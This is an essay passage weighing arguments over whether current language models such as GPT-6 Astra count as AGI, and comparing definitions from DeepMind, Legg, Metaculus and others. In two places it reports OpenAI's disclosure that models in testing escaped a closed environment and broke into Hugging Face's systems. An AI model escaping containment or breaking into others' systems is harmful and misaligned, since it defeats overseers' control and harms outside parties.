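Chen and colleagues start from clear cases: a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. They look for strong performance in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, but don't offer an exact threshold, which they think would be arbitrary. In the university's account of the article, Erika Johnson writes that Chen and colleagues don't require a generally intelligent system to be perfect, master every field, think as humans do or surpass them.

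Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. At the lowest tier, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that few humans reach the third.

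Most people would fail the expert tier too, so general intelligence can't require passing it, but passing is extra evidence. Chen and colleagues point out that people credit each other with general intelligence on much less evidence. But Mitchell's warning about the bar exam also applies to olympiad medals. A machine's medal is weaker evidence of its other abilities than a person's would be.

A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thought the comparison was also unfair because the models have data, memory and energy that no person has, and a person with the same resources might do at least as well. Chen and colleagues had already answered a similar complaint about the amount of data that models need. They wrote that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard is just as good a player as one who took a year. That answer is enough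 if the question is what a system can do, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks, as some researchers do, that intelligence is partly the ability to learn a lot from little data.

### The giant look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks the argument goes wrong at the start, where Chen and colleagues adopt a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Maudlin replied in both online discussions that a big enough look-up table could handle any task that involves typing. The table would contain a suitable answer to everything anyone might enter, and nobody would call a computer intelligent for just finding the right line.

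Nobody could build it, either. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are 30¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷) possible messages of only 100 characters, while the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says his point is conceptual. If an unintelligent system could produce all the right outputs even in principle, then producing them can't be what intelligence is.

He is right, and his example defeats any definition of intelligence purely in terms of outputs. It is also a problem for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's advice to improve the test, because a complete table would already contain the answers to the better test. But Chen and colleagues can give up the definition and still treat good performance as strong evidence of intelligence. For that purpose, the size of the table matters a great deal. A model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹³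 bits. It has room for only a tiny fraction of the possible messages and their answers, so when it regularly answers new messages well, it must be doing something other than looking up the answers.

How language models produce their answers is in dispute. One participant in a discussion at Leiter Reports held that they only interpolate, filling gaps between examples they have seen, but added that most human work, including science, is interpolation too. Another, who has reviewed research on the models' inner workings, replied that interpolation is hard to distinguish from extrapolation in data with so many dimensions, because nearly every new input falls outside the range of the examples. He or she also cited Anthropic's work on "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. Induction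 heads can do this even with a random sequence that appears nowhere in the training text, which is hard to describe as retrieval.

Maudlin answers the point about size by arguing that language models prove an unintelligent system with generally good outputs needn't be bigger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

### Does it matter how the machine works?

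Maudlin also objects to the premise that the same evidence should count equally for people and machines. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real. If she learned that many people had spent a long time making convincing imitations, and that the shop might stock them, she would need more than a glance. Engineers trained language models on human writing, and Maudlin thinks it is reasonable, not prejudiced, to take that into account.

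Some invented figures show how much difference this can make. Suppose an intelligent candidate, human or machine, has a 90% chance of passing a hard exam. An unintelligent person without notes might have a 1% chance, while an unintelligent machine trained on thousands of similar exams might have a 50% chance. If the examiner starts with even odds in each case, the probability that a person who passes is intelligent is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or about 99%. For a machine that passes, the probability is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%.

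So the same result can reasonably count for less when it comes from a machine. This weakens the inference but doesn't defeat it, because the examiner can set tasks where the training text would help little, and success on those tasks counts for more. Maudlin told another commenter that he would never call a system intelligent based on its output alone. His fruit example doesn't support a claim that strong, because enough evidence can still persuade a suspicious shopper.

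Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, takes the objection further. He argues that intelligence has no competing explanation in humans because nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour. Engineers do know that language models work by statistical prediction of the next token, and he thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do without attributing intelligence to them.

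Explaining a system's behaviour by its mechanism doesn't rule out that the system is intelligent. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action in terms of cells and chemistry, people would still be intelligent. "Predicting the next token" also describes the task a model was trained on without explaining how the model does it. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful." Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle, but he would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for, a standard that no machine obeying the laws of physics could meet.

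The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that weighing evidence cannot settle whether AI is intelligent. He compares AI to the stage magic of Penn and Teller. However good the act becomes, the audience knows it isn't real magic, because sleight of hand is the wrong kind of method. He takes intelligence to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. A computer, he says, responds only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meaning, so improving a program only improves its simulation of intelligence.

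If Feser is right, no performance by a computer could be evidence of intelligence, so the inference from behaviour fails. But his analogy depends on already knowing that the method can't produce the real thing. We know this about magic because magic, by definition, doesn't work by ordinary means. People have long disputed whether ordinary physical processes can produce a grasp of meaning, and brain cells respond to physical signals too. Feser can reply that the human intellect is not wholly material, as he believes, but few people who doubt that AGI has arrived would want to rely on that claim.

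Some of his readers asked what a machine without real intelligence would be unable to do in practice. One pointed out that a computer that could do every job and make scientific discoveries unaided would have the same effects on the world whether its intelligence was real or simulated.

### Agency and a body

Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't form their own goals. Even coding agents, which can draft features and fix bugs by themselves, usually wait for a user to start them. But Chen and colleagues deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They argue that a system like the Oracle of Delphi that answered accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent.

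Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, found this much too brief. He thinks a generally intelligent system plausibly has to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. Someone who holds that view will say the Oracle is intelligent but not *generally* intelligent, so the example won't change anyone's mind.

Recent systems have weakened the objection in practice. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports OpenAI's claim that Astra, once it has a goal, can research a topic, update records or install software largely on its own. OpenAI also disclosed in July, as Fried notes, that models in testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A system that does this can find its own intermediate steps towards a goal, though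 it is much less clear that any model chooses its goals.

A participant at Leiter Reports proposed a more precise way to ask about agency. An experienced painter and a child slapping paint on a canvas might make the same movements, but only the painter shows skill, because the painter does one thing in order to achieve another. For a model, the participant's question is whether it represents a step it carries out as a means to the result. The participant saw no barrier in principle to answering yes, and thought one could do so without deciding whether the model is conscious.

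If general intelligence requires a system to set its own goals, then the inference fails for current models, however many olympiad medals they win. If it requires only pursuing someone else's goal flexibly, the objection is much weaker than it was when people mostly used these models to answer questions. The choice matters to OpenAI, whose charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," which would exclude a system that only answers questions.

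The objection that general intelligence requires a body is easier to answer. Chen and colleagues mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and an imaginary alien who talks to people by radio. Conner reasonably answers that Hawking was an embodied human being who directed his own life. He also says that the serious form of the objection concerns feedback, because a general intelligence has to respond to its surroundings and adapt. But a system can get feedback without a body. A program exploring an ARC-AGI-3 environment acts, observes the result and tries something else. Lacking a body does limit the tasks on which a model can show ability, which narrows the evidence but doesn't defeat the inference that the model is generally intelligent. A strict requirement to move about would also exclude some paralysed people.

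### Human tasks and human bias

Daniel Story, also commenting at Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks that humans can do and then accuse critics of "anthropocentric bias" for bringing up the body. If controlling one's movements is a human cognitive ability, the alien on the radio may be intelligent but doesn't have AGI by their definition.

They could reply that moving a limb is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions. Either reply would require someone to list the tasks that count. Such a list would also answer Feser's objection that the definition is circular because "cognitive" usually means "requiring intelligence". They could instead leave humans out of the definition, as Legg and Hutter did, but then "human-level" in their own title would have no obvious meaning.

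The charge of bias is fair against a critic who insists that a machine must do human tasks in the human way, but not against one who simply takes the list of human tasks seriously. So Story's objection doesn't change the evidence about language models, but it does defeat the paper's claim that the conclusion is "straightforward". The blog post *Turing cycles* makes a similar complaint about the question in the paper's title. Its author writes that human-level intelligence is a grab bag of abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect machines to have such jagged abilities and call the result "strange intelligence".

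### The declarations of September 2026

The executives who announced AGI in September relied on none of this work. Greg Brockman's most careful remarks are in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the company announced Astra. He called AGI "this almost blurry thing" and said people have their own definitions. Later he said that "we're into the AGI era now", but he was vague about which model had begun it: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model." He thought OpenAI would cross most people's threshold somewhere among those models.

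At the press briefing on 3 September he went a little further. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as predicting that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and adding that "it might be about this model." He then gave his own view, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Business Standard points out that OpenAI did not make the claim formally in its launch materials.

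Ekonomist's *Yeni modeli Astra’yı duyurdu*, a Turkish report that draws on The Guardian, says Brockman's reasons included the solving of century-old mathematical problems and the models' usefulness in the economy and in people's personal lives. The mathematics would be evidence for Chen and colleagues' highest tier if the solutions are correct and Astra produced them. Chen and colleagues would not count the economic usefulness, because they regard speed, efficiency and profit as possible results of general intelligence, not part of it.

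OpenAI's leaders also disagreed about how much the question mattered. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to the Australian magazine Information Age, but allowed that it was "sort of" here, or at least close. OpenAI has described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked the magazine which humans that meant and what the systems were supposed to be smarter at.

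People who agree that AGI is already here can disagree by years about when it arrived. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right in 2023, or Chen and colleagues were right in February 2026, then AGI existed before Astra, and Astra was a better example of it. If Astra was the first system to reach the threshold, they were wrong at the time, even if their arguments hold for later models.

On 6 September, Jensen Huang wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." He congratulated OpenAI and, as The Free Press Journal reports, noted that the company had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems and that another 400,000 Nvidia processors were on the way. Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. The post was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In the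 first, made before Astra existed, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

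## The case for calling them weak but general systems

Someone can think Huang was wrong to announce AGI without thinking that Astra is a narrow system. A ten-year-old can read a story, follow an argument, fry an egg and learn a card game. Most adults do all of these better, but nobody concludes that the child has a narrow mind. On a middle view of current AI, generality comes in degrees, and a system can cover a wide range of tasks while doing many of them poorly. Such a system is weak but general. The older phrase "weak AI" is different, since it usually means narrow AI.

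In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd treats breadth and level as continuous scales, so any line between general and other systems is partly arbitrary. He calls the models of early 2026 "impressively general, but not yet AGI". Others are willing to call the same models AGI with a qualifier such as "emerging" or "baby". The schemes behind these qualifiers use different human comparison groups and allow different numbers of failures.

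### DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades narrow and general systems on the same scale.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
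| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It reaches a given level by meeting that level's standard on most of these tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify the exact percentage, but they expect it to be very high but below 100%, since people are also inconsistent and still count as generally intelligent.

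"Skilled adults" are people who already have the skill in question, so only literate, fluent speakers count when the task is writing English. The comparison with skilled adults applies only from Competent upwards, which makes the step up from Emerging very large. Someone who knows no French can hardly translate a French sentence, so a machine that produces a rough version meets the Emerging standard. To be Competent, it has to match the median person who can translate French, so a machine that outperforms 45% of those people is still only Emerging.

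In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chat models were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right. They agreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that generality was crucial but didn't think it was enough for AGI, and they placed the two men's idea of AGI at the Emerging level.

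They revised the paper in September 2025, renaming level 4, previously "Virtuoso". The revision still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved", and Todd cites it as evidence about the models of 2026. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the revision kept the assessment and examples from 2023. A model that wins a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad performs above the Emerging level in mathematics.

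The more recent *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean the Competent level and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. It describes that level as the ability of the median human, without specifying that this person is skilled, which is a much easier standard to meet on tasks that most people have never learned.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also changed the comparison group in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up from DeepMind. They propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. People and machines would take the same tests of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and a machine's score on each would be the percentage of people it outperformed. They would not average scores across faculties, so a machine that lagged behind people in any one faculty would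 not match the generality of human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with imaginary systems. They think existing tests are too patchy to rate real systems reliably, especially on attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

### Legg's minimal AGI

Legg is an author of both DeepMind papers, but he uses a simpler scale in the podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (Google DeepMind, 2025). He defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". "Full AGI" can do everything that human minds can achieve, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Superintelligence goes far beyond that, though he admits that every definition of it he has tried has had serious problems.

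He set the minimum at what people can typically do because a machine could meet a lower bar and still fail at things we expect of people, while many people would fail to meet a much higher one. He would first test the machine on a large set of tasks for which he already knew how people typically perform, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team with access to its inner workings would spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine can't.

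Despite its name, minimal AGI is a demanding standard. A machine that does as well as a typical person on 980 out of 1,000 tasks might well earn a level under Morris and colleagues' scheme, but it would fail Legg's test. Most people would fail it too. If 99% of people could do each of the 1,000 tasks, and failing one made a person no more likely to fail another, only about one person in 23,000 could do them all. In reality the same people tend to fail several tasks, so more would pass. Legg could consistently reply that he is comparing the machine with people in general, not with any one person, but minimal AGI would then require a breadth that few individuals have.

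Shane Legg's scale has no category for a weak general system. When a podcast host asked whether current models showed "little sparks" of AGI, he answered that it was "a lot more than sparks". He still thought they fell short of minimal AGI because they were bad at learning over long periods and at reasoning about scenes and diagrams. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later.

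### Baby AGI, weak AGI and breadth on its own

An online essay from 2025 sets a much lower bar for AGI, partly out of impatience with definitions that few people could meet. It defines "baby AGI" as any system that can solve new problems at a level well inside the human range, even if below average. The essay argues that such systems clearly existed by then, beginning with either GPT-4 or the first models trained to reason at length. "Weak AGI", which the author thought was almost here, reasons as well as an average person but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning. "Strong AGI" can do everything that an average person can do on a computer.

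There is some reason to treat memory as optional. Some people with brain damage can't form new memories, yet they can still hold a conversation and reason about a problem, and it would be strange to deny that they have general intelligence. They did spend years learning before the injury, but a language model also learns a great deal during training, before anyone uses it.

Other writers use the same labels differently. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes weak AGI as performing tasks at the average human level and sometimes above it, and makes no special allowance for missing memory. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) reserves "Baby AGI" for a level that is much harder to reach. A claim that weak AGI or baby AGI exists is therefore hard to assess without knowing which criteria it uses.

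Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, measure breadth on a separate scale, without naming a comparison group. A system at G.0 can't do any task. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is at G.1. A Waymo self-driving car, which handles a set of closely related tasks, is at G.2. G.3 requires success in several domains that call for different abilities, such as language and logic. G.4 requires success in most domains of human thought, and G.5 in all of them.

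Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put both ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. Claude scores one level higher on each of their separate scales for autonomy, effect on the world and the complexity of the goals a system can pursue. Their scheme separates breadth from skill more cleanly than DeepMind's ladder does, but not completely. They require "mastery" at G.2 but only that the agent "operate successfully" at G.3, so ChatGPT-3.5 qualified at G.3 although it had mastered very little.

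### Metaculus's four tests

The most concrete definition of a weak general system comes from the forecasting site Metaculus. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets four tests that a typical college-educated person is supposed to pass easily. A single unified system must pass all four, and a bundle of four specialist programs doesn't qualify. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress in a game. The question originally asked about "artificial general intelligence" and was given its milder wording later.

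One test is a Turing test hard enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize. According to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, the machine has to convince judges that it is the human and that the human is the machine. Morris and colleagues accept that language models already pass some versions of the Turing test, but passing an easier version doesn't show that a model would pass this one, since fooling a casual partner is much easier than fooling a judge who is trying to identify the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one.

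The Winograd test measures whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "Anna thanked Ruth because she had helped", a reader has to know that people thank those who help them to see that "she" is Ruth. The pass mark is 90%. *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, from gentic.news, is not a strong source, but it reports that Mollick thinks GPT-3 had already passed. The question requires a robust version of the test, so he may be overrating GPT-3, but it would be surprising if a leading model failed today.

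For the SAT, an American college entrance exam, the machine has to reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that was a score of 600 out of 800, which models that win olympiad medals should reach comfortably. One wording of the question also limits the training data to fewer than ten SAT exams, which would be hard to verify for a model trained on much of the web.

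The remaining test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984. The machine has to learn it from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms in less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play. According to gentic.news, Mollick considers an old Atari game the only test left. A trader in the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against success because of this game and the need for a unified system. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, another test of exploration, suggest it might do well at the game. But the question requires a system that someone has "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a good result on a similar test doesn't count.

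Current models have very probably met the Winograd and SAT standards, but the Turing test is in dispute and no one has publicly shown a model meeting the Atari standard. Even a full pass might not prove much. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* points out that an engineer could take a model such as GPT-5 and train it specially on SAT questions, Winograd sentences and the Atari game. It would be a single network and could explain its answers, but it would have been trained for the particular tasks on the list, as Gato was.

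### Why the forecast moved later

In July 2023, Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) noted that the expected date for human-like AI had come forward by about 25 years since early 2020. The date has mostly moved later since then, although the models have improved greatly.

| Date of forecast | Median answer | Time still to wait |
|---|---|---|
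| July 2023 | January 2026 | 30 months |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 24 months |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months |

The passage of time can explain most of the delay. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the system would appear by September 2025, 50% by December 2026 and 75% by October 2029. September 2025 passed without it, which ruled out the first 25 percentage points. The new median should therefore lie halfway through the remaining 75 points, where the old forecast reached 62.5%. That is midway between the old 50% and 75% marks, or around May 2028 if the probability was spread evenly between them. More of it probably fell near the beginning of that period, which would make the date somewhat earlier.

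The median could therefore have moved more than a year later without anyone becoming more pessimistic about AI. By the end of October 2025, it had moved only to October 2027, so progress may have made the forecasters slightly more optimistic. The same calculation with the Metaculus figures for August 2025 gives a median of about November 2028 once January 2026 had passed, slightly later than the date forecasters gave in July 2026.

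The details of the question probably matter too, because better programming or legal research doesn't bring the date closer if the missing evidence is a game of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and an AI company has little to gain from playing one in public. The forecasters' explanations don't help much, since by October 2025 the two most popular factors listed on the page were a war over Taiwan and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna.

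### Where the schemes put GPT-6 Astra

Placing Astra in these schemes takes some judgement, because their makers rated older models or none.

| Scheme | Comparison group | Requirement | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Unskilled people for Emerging, skilled adults above it | The level's standard on most non-physical tasks | At least Emerging; Competent is unproven |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with an upper secondary education | To match people, no lag in any of ten faculties | No rating until the tests exist |
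| Legg's scale | What people can typically do | No failure that a determined team can find | Not shown to be minimal AGI |
| The 2025 essay | The average person | New problems for baby, average reasoning for weak, any computer task for strong | Baby AGI, probably weak AGI; strong is unproven |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | None named | Success across a number of domains | At least G.3, arguably G.4 |
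| Anthony's Metaculus question | A typical college-educated person | Four tests passed by one system | Not shown to qualify |

These verdicts on Astra can all be correct. It handles a wide range of tasks, some better than others, and the schemes differ mainly in how they treat its weaknesses. One lasting weakness is enough to fail Legg's test but would hardly affect a G.3 rating. The Metaculus verdict is the least informative because a few days of testing could reverse it without any change in the model.

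### What a low entry level is worth

A low threshold for generality can make the word "general" nearly useless. Todd suggests that even GPT-2 may have been general but weak. If GPT-2 and Astra are both general systems, the word doesn't help anyone choose between them. The Emerging level has a similar problem, because it covers everything from the chatbots of 2023 to systems that fall just short of the median skilled adult on most tasks.

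People also expect a lot from anything called "AGI". One critic of the term "baby AGI" objected that humanity's most interesting achievements depend on abilities most people lack, and that readers who have heard for years about the dangers of AGI will assume any AGI has those abilities. Todd worries that calling today's models AGI is "rhetorically deflationary", because people who hear that AGI has arrived and see life go on much as before may conclude that it was never a big deal.

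Defenders of the low entry level reply that it is more useful to compare current models with earlier machines. A Waymo car can drive through a city but can't summarise a letter. Legg argues that a phrase such as "advanced AI" doesn't convey this difference, because it applies equally to AlphaFold. Even Todd concedes that calling a current model AGI highlights how much more general it is than past systems.

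This is a good reason to call the models general, but not much of a reason to call them AGI without a qualifier, because most definitions of AGI also require a level of performance that the models haven't clearly reached. "Weak but general" distinguishes the models from single-task programs and avoids most of the confusion that worries Todd.

It is little help in judging risk, however. Morris and colleagues hoped their levels would help policymakers anticipate dangers. They expected risks below the Expert level to come mostly from people misusing AI, and they thought fully autonomous agents would probably require the Exceptional level. Yet OpenAI's models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face although nobody had shown that they could match even the median skilled adult on most tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's separate scale for autonomy is more useful here. Morris and colleagues had also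 warned that the order in which a system acquires skills could matter, since one that learned chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics might be dangerous.

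## The case that definitions of AGI exclude most people

The 2025 essay that proposed the label "baby AGI" was mainly a complaint that some definitions of AGI are so demanding that almost no human would meet them, although humans are the standard examples of general intelligence. Its author concluded that any sensible definition should include at least the average person, and arguably most people.

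Shane Legg made a similar complaint on X in 2023. He wrote that he thought AGI was not far off, and defined it as a machine that does better than people typically do on virtually all the cognitive tasks they can typically do. He added that some people now wanted to "set the AGI bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it", which he took as a sign of how much progress the field had made. Gary Marcus quotes the remark in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* and answers that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human at arithmetic.

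People who say that a definition of AGI excludes humans may mean that it sets a standard few people meet, or that it requires a particular ability, such as sight, movement or forming new memories, that some plainly intelligent people lack. These objections need separate answers, because someone who can't see would still fail an easier vision test.

### Which human?

*How to test for artificial general intelligence* calls it reasonable to define AGI as AI that can do "any intellectual task that a human can". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give "everything a human can do" as a common definition, then ask whether humans are general themselves.

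The phrase "a human" is ambiguous. It could mean one person or whichever person can do the task in question. Suppose a translator, a tax lawyer and a chess master can each do two difficult things that the others can't. To match any one of them, a machine needs only that person's two skills. To do anything that a human in the group can do, it needs all six, and each of the three people would fail that test badly. With eight billion people in the group, the machine has to speak every living language and follow every proof that any mathematician understands, which no person has ever come close to doing.

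The 2025 essay calls the confusion an accidental sleight of hand. "Anything a human can do" includes what Einstein did, which most people could never have done, yet the phrase sounds like it describes ordinary ability. A writer can therefore present AGI as a human-level milestone and then declare it very distant because current models fall far short of it, even though nearly all humans do too.

Eddy Keming Chen told Johnson that people wrongly expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, which "no individual human can do". He and his co-authors think commercial expectations make this worse. Industry leaders want perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which no one requires of an individual person.

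Some proposed tests require a specific achievement instead of comparing the machine with a human. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a survey of definitions of AGI and human-level AI, describes one from a book by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in which a machine has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Most people would struggle even to keep the original sum. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* mocks such standards, listing PhD-level mathematics, prizewinning fiction and stock-market fortunes, "because, of course, that's what it means to be human."

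Choosing a single human as the standard is also difficult. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level" has no clear meaning because people differ too much in ability, culture, education and access to tools. Nobody has agreed which tasks to use, how to combine the results, or how much time and equipment the human should get. He concludes that the phrase is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a definition. That is true of the phrase alone, but a definition can avoid much of the problem by stating which people it means.

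### Who would fail each definition

Helen Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, observes that similar-looking definitions differ on whether a machine must match people or exceed them, and on whether it must do so at all tasks or only cognitive ones. These differences might not have mattered much in practice while it seemed possible that AI would advance smoothly from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate. They matter a great deal when the same model can do doctoral mathematics and fail at something a child finds easy.

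One of the most detailed definitions, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), requires an AGI to be at least as versatile and skilled in its thinking as a "well-educated adult". The paper measures this with ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

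Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid the "any human" problem by testing for abilities that well-educated individuals often have, not the pooled knowledge of all such people. But a full score requires mastery of everything on the list, and they acknowledge that it represents a "highly proficient" person, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. Their sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and the value of *k* for which the integral of *kxe*^(−2*x*) from zero to infinity equals 1. Many graduates would get some of these wrong. Another item requires a short video of somebody typing on a keyboard, which no adult can produce without a camera or a computer.

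The mathematics questions would also exclude nearly everyone who lived more than a few centuries ago. Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that high-school students who pass calculus do something that was "completely outside the realm of possibility" for people a few hundred years ago, but that today's students aren't necessarily more intelligent.

The definitions below run roughly from the most demanding comparison group to the least.

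| Comparison group | Definition | Who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Any human, chosen task by task | "Any intellectual task that a human can", in *How to test for artificial general intelligence* | Everyone |
| The best humans | Legg's full AGI, which The Decoder describes as including new scientific theories and symphonies | Virtually everyone, including Einstein, who wrote no symphonies |
| Workers, with no level stated | OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Everyone, because nobody can do most jobs |
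| The top tenth of skilled adults | The Expert level of Morris and colleagues | Nine in ten practitioners of any one skill, and virtually everyone across most skills |
| The median skilled adult | The Competent level of Morris and colleagues | Half the practitioners of any one skill, and virtually everyone across most skills |
| The well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues' 100 points | Most people, including anyone who is blind, deaf or unable to form new memories |
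| The ordinary adult with an upper secondary education | Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties | Anyone who lags behind the sample in one faculty |
| What people can typically do | Legg's minimal AGI | Anyone who can't do one of the typical tasks |

Even a highly skilled person wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition, which covers most economically valuable work. A good surgeon outperforms most humans at surgery but can't also fly an airliner, draft a merger agreement and repair a turbine. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson to measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Any individual person would score close to zero on that scale. It may suit Nilsson's purpose of measuring progress towards automation, but it is a poor guide to whether somebody is intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also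 note that a definition based on economic value treats other kinds of work as worth less.

The definitions in the last two rows use ordinary people as the standard, but they still exclude many ordinary people because a system must meet that standard on everything.

### Ten abilities and one pass mark

Suppose a test measures ten abilities and sets each pass mark at the median, so half of all people pass any one part. If the abilities are unrelated, the probability that a person passes all ten parts is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

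But people who score high on one ability tend to score high on others, so suppose instead that the scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) and that every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0 would mean that a person's score on one ability didn't help predict their score on another, and 1 would mean that it predicted the other score perfectly.

Eleven random numbers per person are enough to produce such scores. They all come from the same bell curve, centred on zero. One of them, *S*, contributes to all ten abilities, and each of the other ten, *e*₁ to *e*₁₀, contributes to just one:

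scoreᵢ = S + eᵢ

Half of the variation in each score comes from *S*, which is why any two scores correlate at 0.5. A person passes part *i* by scoring above the median, which is zero, so *e*ᵢ must be greater than −*S*. They pass all ten parts when −*S* is lower than all ten *e*'s. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, −*S* is another number from the same curve as the *e*'s, and each of the eleven numbers has the same chance of being the lowest. The probability of passing all ten parts is therefore 1 in 11, or about 9%.

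So ten out of eleven people would fail the test, even though a typical score on each part is enough to pass that part. A machine that reached the human median on all ten abilities would be better rounded than most people, even if it excelled at none of them.

Other pass marks give very different results.

| Level required on all ten abilities | Pass rate if the abilities are independent | Pass rate if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
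|---|---|---|
| A level that 95% of people reach | 60% | 75% |
| The median | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| A level that only 10% of people reach | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 600 |

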